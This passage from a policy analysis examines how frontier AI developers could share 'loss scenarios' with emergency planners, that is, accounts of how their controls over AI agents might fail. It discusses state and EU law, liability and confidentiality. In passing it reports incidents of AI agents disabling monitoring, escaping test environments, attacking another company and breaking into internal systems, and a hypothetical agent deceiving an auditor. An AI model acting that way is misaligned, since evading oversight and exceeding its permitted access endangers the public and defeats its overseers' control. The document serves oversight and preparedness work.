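The law requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It would be hard to comply without doing some assessment, but the company decides what form the assessment takes, since the law doesn't require STPA or any other method of hazard analysis.

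For risks from models that customers use, the developer publishes a summary of its assessments when it releases the model, and can redact trade secrets and anything that might endanger security. The duty to send summaries to Cal OES doesn't cover these risks. California's planners might therefore have little beyond what the public can read when preparing for an incident like the FlowGPT one, in which criminals misused an available model.

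Cal OES is otherwise a good recipient, since emergency planning is its job. It must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and somebody writing a plan for AI incidents should qualify. The reporting portal is on the page of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which suggests that cyber specialists may read submissions first. The law allows Cal OES to share incident reports with the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't list the risk summaries among the things it may share. The law also doesn't require Cal OES to write a plan or hold an exercise.

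Incident reports won't fill the gap, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is injured. The only other incidents that count are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. This explains how a state official could conclude that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the threshold, although hundreds of agents had attacked another company.

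The quarterly summaries could have covered the danger earlier, because they don't depend on anyone getting hurt. But SB 53 doesn't define "internal use", and a company might argue that testing a model isn't using it. The summaries are also exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't find out whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned test agents reaching the internet.

#### New York

New York nearly gave its emergency planners much more information. The version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in 2025 required large developers to make unredacted safety and security protocols available to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version repealed that text. Developers will instead send quarterly risk summaries, like California's,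 to a new office within the Department of Financial Services known as DIGIT.

DIGIT is part of a financial regulator, not an emergency planning agency, but it can forward both the summaries and incident reports to other government bodies. The law lists coordination among the reasons to do so. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that the emergency services division has also been part of the state's effort to implement the law. An official there might therefore see a summary if someone at DIGIT recognised its importance, whereas California's planners don't need another agency to forward the summaries to them.

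Quarterly summaries could help with long-term plans but would often arrive too late to help prevent an incident. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that summaries will be due within 30 days of the end of each quarter. If this rule had applied in 2026, OpenAI would have had until 30 July, more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, to report anything it concluded from its May sighting of an agent on the internet.

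New York has stronger powers to ask for more information later. DIGIT can consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency, so it could plausibly require loss scenarios without a new law. It will also hold the names of three contacts at every large developer. Their role is to answer official inquiries under the act, and the law doesn't require them to be available outside working hours, but a duty officer would at least know whom to try first. Large developers will share the cost of running the scheme, much as British chemical operators can be required to pay for external plans.

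The state is also building the expertise to check what companies send. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. If DIGIT asked for a loss scenario, the centre might be able to test whether the failure could happen, which no one was available to do for players in the FlowGPT exercises.

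#### Illinois

Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) confirms that AI companies will send the risk summaries required by the Illinois law to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. They will send incident reports to the same agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. The agency also handles nuclear emergencies in Illinois, which has more reactors than any other state, so it has long experience of exercises with private operators. It is probably the best prepared of the three recipients to turn a company's scenario into an exercise, provided it hires people who understand AI.

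Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits. Under the engrossed bill, an official text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer would check each year from 2028 whether the developer had complied with the law's requirements on safety frameworks. The auditor would assess the developer's internal controls in detail and could see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents.

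An auditor might read loss scenarios for this purpose and notice that nobody below the chief executive can overrule the head of research. But the emergency agency would get a redacted audit report, from which the company could remove anything that might endanger its cybersecurity or trade secrets. The person who best understands the company's weaknesses would therefore have no role in an emergency.

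#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for something closer to a loss scenario than any of the state laws do. Companies can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and covers four kinds of risk in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

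A signatory identifies the systemic risks of its AI model and develops scenarios of how each could occur. It uses these scenarios to model the risks, then combines the results with tests of the AI model to estimate how serious each risk is. It describes this work in a Model Report, along with its safeguards and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. It normally gives the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the market.

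The AI Office therefore receives the results of work based on scenarios. But a scenario written for the Code could describe criminals using a model to attack a power grid and not explain why the developer's staff would fail to stop them. A company that used STPA could include LS7.3.1 in its report, though the Code doesn't require that kind of analysis. Because the company uses the report to argue that the risks are acceptable, the report has the same limitation for a planner as a safety case.

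The AI Office checks compliance. It does not plan for emergencies either, and the Code has no routine step for passing Model Reports to the national bodies that would handle a disaster. Signatories publish summaries when needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, but these can omit sensitive details. The reports also come too late for incidents inside a company, because they are due when a model goes on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing.

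Signatories of the Code must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, and must eventually include a root cause analysis, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. The causes it identifies could improve the next set of loss scenarios. Not every frontier company has to follow these procedures. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

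#### Federal arrangements in the United States

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 instead focused on the models themselves. *Coleman’s AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) says the order set up classified benchmarks for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and told agencies to develop a voluntary framework for reviewing them. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) puts the period of government access at up to 30 days before release.

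Officials with access to a model can test what it can do, such as whether it finds serious software flaws, but they can't learn from this how the developer's staff would handle an alarm. In Mylius's example, a government tester could run the research agent for a month, see it try to leak code, and still not know that the security team would wait for permission to stop it. A developer's account of its procedures might also badly understate what the model can do, so a government preparing for an incident would want both that account and access to the model.

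The review process is secret, so companies may also be giving officials written risk assessments. Nothing public suggests that emergency planners receive them. The framework excludes models that anyone can download, and Coleman reports that companies should share covered models close to public release. The framework would therefore largely exclude models that stay inside a company, even though both OpenAI incidents began with internal agents.

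In June, the government did act on an account of how a safeguard could fail. Coleman writes that Amazon reportedly told officials how users could bypass the protections on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and a more capable related model for all customers. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July after strengthening its filters. The information was useful to officials, but other companies have probably noticed that they used it to restrict a product rather than to prepare for an incident.

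The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with the president on 29 September, covers their internal safety arrangements. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

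These commitments are voluntary, and none of those that Reuters describes would give emergency planners a loss scenario. Companies would have far more to share if the standards required them to analyse how their own controls might fail, and required auditors to check the analysis. But The Future Society points out that no federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, so it isn't obvious which federal official would receive a company's loss scenarios.

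### What companies share voluntarily

The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information about frontier AI. The agreement covers vulnerabilities that could compromise a model's safety or security, threats such as attempts to access a model without authorisation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Members can use what they receive only for listed purposes. One is to strengthen incident response plans by working out countermeasures to particular threats in advance, which is nearly the use Mylius had in mind.

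LS7.3.1 doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. The agent's ability to act on its own might count as a worrying capability, and a method it used to get past monitoring might count as a vulnerability. But the most important part of the scenario is that research leaders can overrule the security team, which is a weakness in the company rather than the model. The agreement's examples are mostly technical, such as corrupted training data or prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, so a member that wanted to share the organisational part would have to stretch the definitions. The list of permitted uses includes testing models but doesn't mention tabletop exercises for officials.

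The bigger limitation is that sharing has so far been a pilot among the six member companies, so emergency planners currently get nothing from it directly. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in May 2026 that it was exploring appropriate sharing with governments and hoped to include more AI companies. It also reported that the first year had concretely improved safety and security at member firms, but gave no examples or numbers. The Forum's legal and technical arrangements could be valuable if governments join, because companies would already have a system for exchanging sensitive material.

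Some companies have their own policies on sharing information with governments. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had committed to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its basic standard. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with authorities if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Both policies apply only once a model crosses a threshold, so neither would have led a company to disclose a weakness in its shutdown procedure before that point.

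The institute recorded the most complete preparations at the Chinese company Z.ai. In a survey, Z.ai reported a written emergency plan with a named incident commander, staff on call at all hours, and at least one live drill in the previous year. It also said it had set up 24-hour contacts with the relevant government agencies for particular kinds of risk. These answers are self-reported, but the contacts would meet a practical need that none of the US state laws fully meets. OpenAI described formal response plans and on-call staff in the same survey, but these didn't prevent the July 2026 delays in connecting its own agents with the attack.

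### Two proposals for going further

The "national security case" mentioned earlier as a possible trigger for a response plan comes from Ortega's *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025). Ortega draws on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, arguing that frontier AI could soon cause harm on a similar scale.

Such a case is an argument that a model poses no unacceptable threat to national security. One of its claims might be that the model can't help a technically skilled person who isn't a security expert to find and exploit software flaws. If the company reported an event that weakened this claim, the government agency could coordinate an emergency containment. Afterwards, it could examine the model and the company's documents to find the cause, and then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

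This last power is the most useful addition to Mylius's proposal. If one company's security team turned out to lack the authority to stop an agent, the agency could make every developer settle whether its own team has that authority. If sharing were purely voluntary, other companies might never hear about the problem, or might hear about it and do nothing.

But a national security case is an argument that things will go right, and the agency's main chance to investigate causes comes after something has gone wrong. A planner would want to know beforehand how each claim is most likely to fail. Loss scenarios could provide this, perhaps as an annex to the case. Ortega also limits the regime to publicly released systems, which would have excluded both of the 2026 incidents. Ortega accepts in a footnote that companies could write cases for internal systems too, and that extension now looks essential.

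In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil and colleagues suggest a simpler way to get the same knowledge. A government agency such as CISA would regularly interview employees at frontier AI companies, as officials already do in nuclear security and aviation. The paper also recommends permanent government auditors inside the companies, modeled on the inspectors the NRC bases at nuclear plants, and a hotline with trained staff.

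In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, some employees are worried about a dangerous new system but don't know which official to contact or whether they would be taken seriously. Regular interviews would solve the first problem and help with the second, because employees would already have met the official. Interviewers could also ask several members of a security team, separately, who has the authority to shut down an agent. Conflicting answers would reveal a serious weakness that the company's own analysts might have missed and that no written scenario would show.

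Interviews also have drawbacks. Employees may be guarded with a company lawyer in the room, and an official who doesn't know the system may ask the wrong questions. The government can also lose what an interviewer learned when that person changes jobs, as CISA's recent staff losses suggest. A short written list of emergency commands and the most likely ways they could fail would give the interviewer a starting point and remain on file for the next interviewer.

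## Why companies hold loss scenarios back, and what might change that

A written list of how a company's emergency commands could fail would help the next official who interviews its staff, but it would also help a lawyer suing the company. Companies have other reasons to withhold it: a regulator might act on it, a hacker might steal it, and the agency that receives it might do nothing with it. The evidence is much stronger for some of these worries than for others.

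### Liability

In a US negligence case, the person suing generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the company failed to take reasonable care. A loss scenario can help them show both. Suppose an agent leaks a customer's data, and the company's files contain LS7.3.1, dated six months earlier, which describes a late shutdown. The company could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen one. If the head of security still lacked the authority to order a shutdown, the document would also be evidence that managers knew about the problem and accepted it.

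The other side would probably get the document through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material the other requests. The main exception is privilege. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and work-product protection covers material people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither fits loss scenarios well, because engineers write them to make a system safer, usually before anything has gone wrong.

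Courts have mostly taken this view of cybersecurity work, according to *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023). After a 2015 breach, the health insurer Premera tried to withhold technology audits from the two previous years. The court ruled that the audits were a normal part of running the business, even though Premera had put lawyers in charge of them. Tabletop exercises are rarely privileged either, since their main purpose isn't legal advice.

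An analysis might be privileged if a company's lawyer commissioned it solely to find out whether the company was complying with the law. But disclosing it to any outsider, including a government, can waive attorney-client privilege. US courts disagree about whether a company that shows protected material to a regulator must then show it to private plaintiffs too.

#### What California used against OpenAI

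California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and foreseeability is central to its case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an exploitable environment without proper oversight. As evidence of what OpenAI knew, the state cites the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state also cites OpenAI's published reports, including one about internal agents that disabled their monitoring.

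OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state has since included that number in its complaint. This supports companies' fear that what they tell officials will be used against them. However, OpenAI was answering an office that was already investigating it, which is very different from offering a scenario to emergency planners before an incident.

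The state is equally critical of what OpenAI held back. The attorney general says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. His office told reporters that the full scope of the problem is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). A company's lawyers could therefore read the case as a warning against either candour or secrecy.

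An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the suit singles it out over something every major lab has found. No court has ruled on the claims, which are for unfair competition and public nuisance rather than negligence. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which could cost far more.

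In the same month, four advocacy groups sued five AI companies, also in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own statements about catastrophic risk. In one, from the filing for its planned share offering, Anthropic warns that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be more than the whole insurance industry could cover. Companies that sell shares to the public have to tell investors about serious risks, so Anthropic couldn't easily have avoided the subject.

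Plaintiffs can already quote years of general warnings to argue that AI companies knew their products were dangerous, so a loss scenario would add little to that argument. It would help them much more in arguing about a particular failure, because it would show which safeguard the company doubted and why.

#### Whether fear of lawsuits changes what people write

Schwarcz and his co-authors interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. All 23 lawyers they asked said they didn't always encourage a written final report after a breach, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. Lawyers also routinely refused to give insurers, regulators or the police anything in writing. The problem may have grown since courts began giving forensic reports less protection. In *Privilege Under Pressure*, Dissent (2025)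 reports that lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, citing four cases from 2020 to 2023, advise companies to assume that privilege won't cover their communications with a forensic firm.

However, companies prepare loss scenarios before an incident, and almost everyone interviewed said that worries about confidentiality had only a minimal effect on security work before a breach, even though that work is hardly ever privileged. The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* quotes a passage from the study about lawyers who tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring vulnerabilities. Schwarcz and colleagues describe such exceptions as isolated, and say the lawyers mostly just edited the work or had it routed through them.

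So the fear of lawsuits probably doesn't stop many engineers from analysing hazards, but it may well stop their employers from sharing the results. AI companies could also be more cautious than the firms in the study. Most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and the researchers think lawyers overrate the danger. OpenAI, by contrast, was already facing suits from at least eight states over its chatbot before California filed this one. LS7.3.1 is also more embarrassing than a list of software flaws, because it describes managers overruling the security team.

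*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that companies in safety-critical fields have a perverse incentive to avoid documenting dangers. It quotes published legal advice that uses an engineer's email about a design flaw as a cautionary example. It also cites *Grimshaw v. Ford*, the case about fires in the Ford Pinto, where internal communications about a risk helped the plaintiffs. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) accepts that companies' public statements about catastrophic risk strengthen negligence claims against them. But it argues that transparency reduces liability for responsible developers, based on case studies of nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity.

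Both can be right, because the effect depends on what the company does next. A scenario is good evidence of reasonable care if the company has a dated record of the fix, but it is damaging if nobody acted on it. Companies that expect to leave many of their scenarios unfixed therefore have the most to fear from sharing them, and governments most need to see those companies' scenarios.

#### Legal protections and their drawbacks

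Others have proposed a "cybersecurity privilege" that would cover communications between security professionals and their clients, even when no lawyer is involved. A similar privilege for hazard analysis would remove much of the legal risk in writing loss scenarios. Schwarcz and his co-authors oppose extending the privilege to work done before a breach. They found little evidence that such work needs it and expect companies would use it to hide ordinary records from people with a legitimate claim. They would instead protect the response to an incident and require companies to disclose standard facts about what happened.

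A safe harbour is narrower. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes one in which a company could receive a reduced penalty or immunity if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it, with exceptions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts that also discussed a safe harbour, so that companies wouldn't suppress the risks they find. For loss scenarios, the requirement to correct the problem is the most valuable part, because it rewards the fix as well as the disclosure. That requirement would be hard to apply to LS7.3.1, because a company can quickly give the head of security new authority and still not know whether they would use it.

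The most modest option is to protect only the government's copy. Plaintiffs could still demand the original from the company, but nobody could use the copy in court or force officials to hand it over. Writing a loss scenario would be as risky as before, but sharing it would add little risk. That is enough for Mylius's proposal if companies write scenarios anyway.

### Public records and regulators

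Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency can refuse if an exemption applies, and several might cover a loss scenario. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2019, commercial information has counted as confidential if the company customarily keeps it private, at least if the government promised to do the same. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, and Exemption 3 covers anything that another law requires the agency to withhold. Agencies normally consult a company before releasing its commercial information, and the company can sue to block the release.

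A company that shares LS7.3.1 in confidence would therefore have a good chance of keeping it from the public. But the agency has to release any part that isn't exempt, and a judge might find a sentence about who reports to whom neither commercial nor secret. State and foreign governments have their own disclosure rules.

#### Protected critical infrastructure information

A law from 2002 offers much stronger protection. When a company voluntarily gives the cybersecurity agency CISA information about the security of critical infrastructure, the company can ask CISA to accept it as protected critical infrastructure information. If CISA does, federal and state bodies can't release the information under public records laws or use it to regulate the company. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody can use the protected copy directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. Officials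 who disclose it unlawfully can go to prison. But Congress and criminal investigators can still see it, and plaintiffs can still get the same facts from the company.

This programme already exists and is close to the "protect the copy" option, but a loss scenario may not qualify. A scenario in which criminals use a model to attack the power grid probably does. In LS7.3.1, an AI company loses its own code, so the company's lawyers would have to argue that its systems are themselves critical infrastructure, or that the leak would endanger someone else's critical infrastructure. CISA could settle this by announcing that it will accept AI loss scenarios. The programme is also unsuitable for a mandatory scheme because it covers only what companies submit voluntarily.

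#### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

A company might also seek protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" for a cybersecurity purpose. The protections include immunity from liability for the sharing and a guarantee that sharing doesn't waive privilege, but Schwarcz and colleagues point out that they come with many conditions. For example, a company generally has to use a particular Department of Homeland Security process and remove personal information first.

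The Act would cover only part of LS7.3.1. The technical route the agent used to send code out could count as a threat indicator, but the security team's reluctance to overrule research leaders almost certainly couldn't.

The Act may also expire soon. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and it has lapsed twice since, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The current extension runs to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House-passed defence bill would renew the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, and that 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that section. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech, according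 to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

On 3 December the Senate majority leader took the first step towards a vote on a package that will fund the government and may include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) describes the negotiations. The Act could be extended for nine years, for another few weeks or not at all. What companies shared while the Act was in force stays protected if it lapses, but a lawyer can't promise that a document a company plans to send in January will be protected. Industry groups say the Treasury's new clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, Gold Eagle, also depends on the Act.

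#### When sharing becomes evidence for a regulator

Companies also worry that a regulator will act on what they share. In June, for example, the government restricted Anthropic's models after hearing how users could bypass the models' protections. Companies can also be accused of breaking commitments they put in writing. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own published framework required, as Fortune (2026) reported. California's SB 53 makes such frameworks binding. OpenAI told Fortune that the group had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous".

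If a loss scenario lists the company's planned fixes, a regulator might treat the list as a commitment. That gives the company a reason to write vaguely, when planners need specifics. A sharing agreement could state that proposed fixes aren't binding. Companies could then promise officials anything, so the agreement should at least require them to report later which fixes they made.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing can accidentally trigger reporting duties. This applies most clearly to scenarios based on real events. If an engineer sees a test agent reach the internet, writes a loss scenario about it and sends it to an agency, the company may have shown that it knew about a reportable incident, and when it knew. The Forum also says that legal ambiguity about what companies may share can by itself undermine sharing.

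A law could provide that sharing a scenario with government doesn't count as an incident report or start any deadline. But a company might then hide a real incident among hypothetical ones. The simplest safeguard is to ask on the first page whether any part of the scenario has happened. If so, the normal reporting rules would apply to the event, and the scenario would stay protected.

### Security and trade secrets

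Some loss scenarios would be dangerous if they leaked. In LS17.2.1, an agent persuades an auditor to approve malicious code. An attacker who read it would learn which person to deceive and that nobody checks that person's decision. A competitor would learn less from it, although a full hazard analysis might reveal how a company trains its models or what its next product can do. AI agents might also read these files. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own research systems, so a file describing what the monitors miss should be stored where agents can't reach it.

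Government agencies get hacked. In January 2024, intruders got into a system at CISA, which advises other organizations on security. The system held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments, which resemble loss scenarios more than most of what agencies hold. CISA found no evidence that the intruders took any data, but told the chemical companies that someone might have seen it. The risk of a breach is a good reason for AI companies to send less detail, or to let officials read the full version only on company premises.

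Companies can lower the risk by sharing different versions with different people, which Jackson and colleagues call tiered disclosure. Security professionals already use a set of labels for this, the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). Under TLP:RED, only the individual recipients may have the information. TLP:AMBER+STRICT limits it to people in the recipient's organisation who need to know, and TLP:AMBER adds that organisation's clients. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within a wider community but not in public, and TLP:CLEAR has no limits. A company would need to choose both a label and how much detail to include, because the labels only restrict how a document is passed on.

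The versions below are constructed for illustration.

| Version of LS7.3.1 | What it contains | Label | What planners can't do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous summary | At one company, a shutdown could come late because managers want to finish their work | GREEN | Call the company or ask whether it has fixed the problem |
| Emergency commands | The company's name, who can stop the agent and how to reach them | AMBER | Work out which reassurances to distrust |
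| Organisational scenario | The above, plus the four causal factors and how long a leak would take | AMBER+STRICT | Have experts test whether the agent could get past the monitors |
| Complete analysis | The above, plus what the monitors miss and the routes out of the network | RED | Show it to most of the people who would respond |

An attacker would benefit most from a scenario's technical details, but a response plan needs little of them beyond an estimate of how fast the code could leave. The organisational causes are more useful to planners, and disclosing them would mostly just embarrass the company. A company that removes "sensitive" material may cut both, even though security would justify removing only the technical route. An official could ask for a reason for each deletion, which would make it harder for the company to present embarrassment as a security concern.

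Removing details also makes a scenario harder to check. The officials in the FlowGPT exercises had to rely on a developer's word, and an anonymous summary would leave them in nearly the same position. The complete analysis could go to a few technical testers, who would tell the planners only whether the scenario was realistic.

The Traffic Light Protocol is a convention that relies on trust, and it doesn't override a subpoena or a public records law. A strict label can also defeat the purpose of sharing. If a scenario is TLP:RED, the officials who read it can't put it in a plan, so the duty officer on call won't know about it. The emergency commands should probably carry the loosest label the company can accept, because they are the part that most people would need quickly.

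### Competition law, reputation and cost

US competition law is mainly a problem when rivals share information with one another. A company that sends a scenario only to a government agency isn't coordinating with rivals. The risk is greater if five developers discuss their shutdown procedures at the same tabletop exercise, and greater still if they agree to delay a product. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 added an explicit exemption for such sharing, but neither the 2014 statement nor the Act clearly covers loss scenarios.

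The documented effect of competition law on AI companies is added legal expense. The Frontier Model Forum had to build legal and technical arrangements that protect intellectual property and comply with competition law before its members could share candidly. Its members then started sharing, so the obstacle was manageable. An agency could reduce it further by meeting each company separately and combining the results itself. A general exemption from competition law would be more convenient for companies, but it would also protect agreements unrelated to safety.

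Companies' reputations do suffer when information becomes public. California's suit quotes OpenAI's own publications, and the resulting headlines called the company a public nuisance. But OpenAI had published these documents or an investigator had demanded them, so they are little evidence of what happens to a document that an agency keeps confidential. When companies share information confidentially, the reputational harm they fear comes mostly from leaks, and the risk depends on how well the agency keeps secrets.

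Writing loss scenarios probably takes weeks of an engineer's time for each analysis, which is a small expense for a frontier AI company. But few people understand both the model and its safeguards, and their time is scarcer than money. They would also have to answer officials' questions and update the scenarios for new models. An agency could keep the work manageable by asking for five scenarios instead of 300.

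### Who in government would receive the scenarios

Mylius doesn't name a recipient, and in the United States there is no obvious one. CISA can offer the strongest confidentiality, because it runs the programme for protected critical infrastructure information, and it has held AI exercises. But it has lost about a third of its staff. The White House has set up an AI task force that promises to protect Americans from AI's cybersecurity risks. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA has been absent from public discussions of the task force, even though it helped write the October practices on AI agents. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure.

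That absence matters to a company deciding where to send a scenario. A scenario sent to CISA will have good legal protection but may not reach the people who would make decisions in a crisis. One sent to the task force may reach those people but lack good legal protection.

NIST's AI centre has staff who test frontier models and could judge whether a scenario is realistic, but it has a small budget and doesn't run emergency responses. It is also part of the Commerce Department, which used export controls against Anthropic in June. A company might hesitate to describe its weaknesses to a department with that power. FEMA knows how to write plans and run exercises but isn't known for AI expertise. The state emergency agencies in California and Illinois couldn't coordinate a national response.

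No single agency has everything this work requires, so it would be reasonable to divide it. CISA could receive and protect the scenarios, NIST's centre could check them, and FEMA could help turn them into exercises. But more people would see each document, and someone would have to be responsible for the finished plan. A government that can't say who that is shouldn't ask for the scenarios yet, because it would create a security risk for the companies without gaining anything.

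#### What companies would get back

Experience with cyber information sharing suggests that companies won't keep contributing if they get little in return. An agency could cheaply offer them useful things such as a phone number that someone always answers, the part of the response plan that concerns them, and the results of any exercise that used their scenario. It could also tell them about weaknesses it had seen at other companies, without naming those companies. For example, a developer would want to know if the security teams at four other developers couldn't stop an agent.

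OpenAI could have used the phone number when it reported the Medicare breach. A company has little reason to send officials hypothetical loss scenarios if it doubts they will read even its urgent warnings.

### Whether protection increases sharing

The best evidence that protection works comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year and soon handed the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes identifying details before anyone else sees the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though not for a crime or an accident.

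The system received about 400 reports a month at first and now gets several thousand. Air traffic has also grown and reporting has become easier, so protection doesn't explain the whole increase. The effect of a legal change is clearer in Denmark, which in 2001 made it compulsory for aviation staff to report mistakes, but also made the reports confidential and free from punishment. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, a 2004 guide by an aviation safety network. An increase that large is hard to explain without the new law. It supports combining a duty to report with protection, but doesn't show what protection would have achieved alone.

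The cybersecurity evidence is much less encouraging. The 2015 Act gave companies legal protection for sharing threat indicators through the government's main channel, a Department of Homeland Security system, but few did so. In June 2018, Nextgov reported that six organisations outside the federal government were contributing to the system, while about 190 were receiving its data. The department's inspector general later found that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a federal agency that had supplied many of them stopped doing so. Companies also share through private groups and personal contacts, and the Act may have helped there.

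The difference may be due to who benefits. A pilot who reports a mistake immediately gains protection from a penalty the FAA might otherwise impose. A company that reported a threat indicator mostly helped other companies, and could receive their indicators whether or not it contributed. Loss scenarios resemble threat indicators because the company that shares them bears the risk, while much of the benefit goes to the public.

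Pilots also report on themselves, whereas a company's lawyers have to approve a loss scenario before the company can share it. The aviation model might therefore work better for AI companies' employees than for the companies. If a member of the security team could describe LS7.3.1 to a neutral body without risking their job, they might do so long before the company would.

Researchers could get better evidence from the 2015 Act's two lapses by comparing how much companies shared in the weeks just before, during and after each one. If the amount barely changed, the Act's protections would look less important than its supporters claim.

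### Voluntary sharing, an intermediary or a legal duty

| Arrangement | Why a company would share | What a planner would probably get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sharing with legal protection | Goodwill, and influence over the plan | Detailed scenarios from the most cooperative companies | Companies with the worst problems can stay out |
| Sharing through an intermediary | Its name stays hidden from regulators | Patterns across companies | A plan needs names and phone numbers |
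| A legal duty | Penalties for refusing | Something from every company | Companies may write as little as the law allows |

Voluntary sharing is the quickest option to arrange. A company could send CISA a scenario this month and ask for protection under the 2002 law. This would be a good test of whether planners can use such documents. Voluntary sharing is less convincing as a permanent arrangement, because the companies with the least to hide will tend to be the ones that take part. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* warns that voluntary transparency can mislead by revealing only what reflects well on a company.

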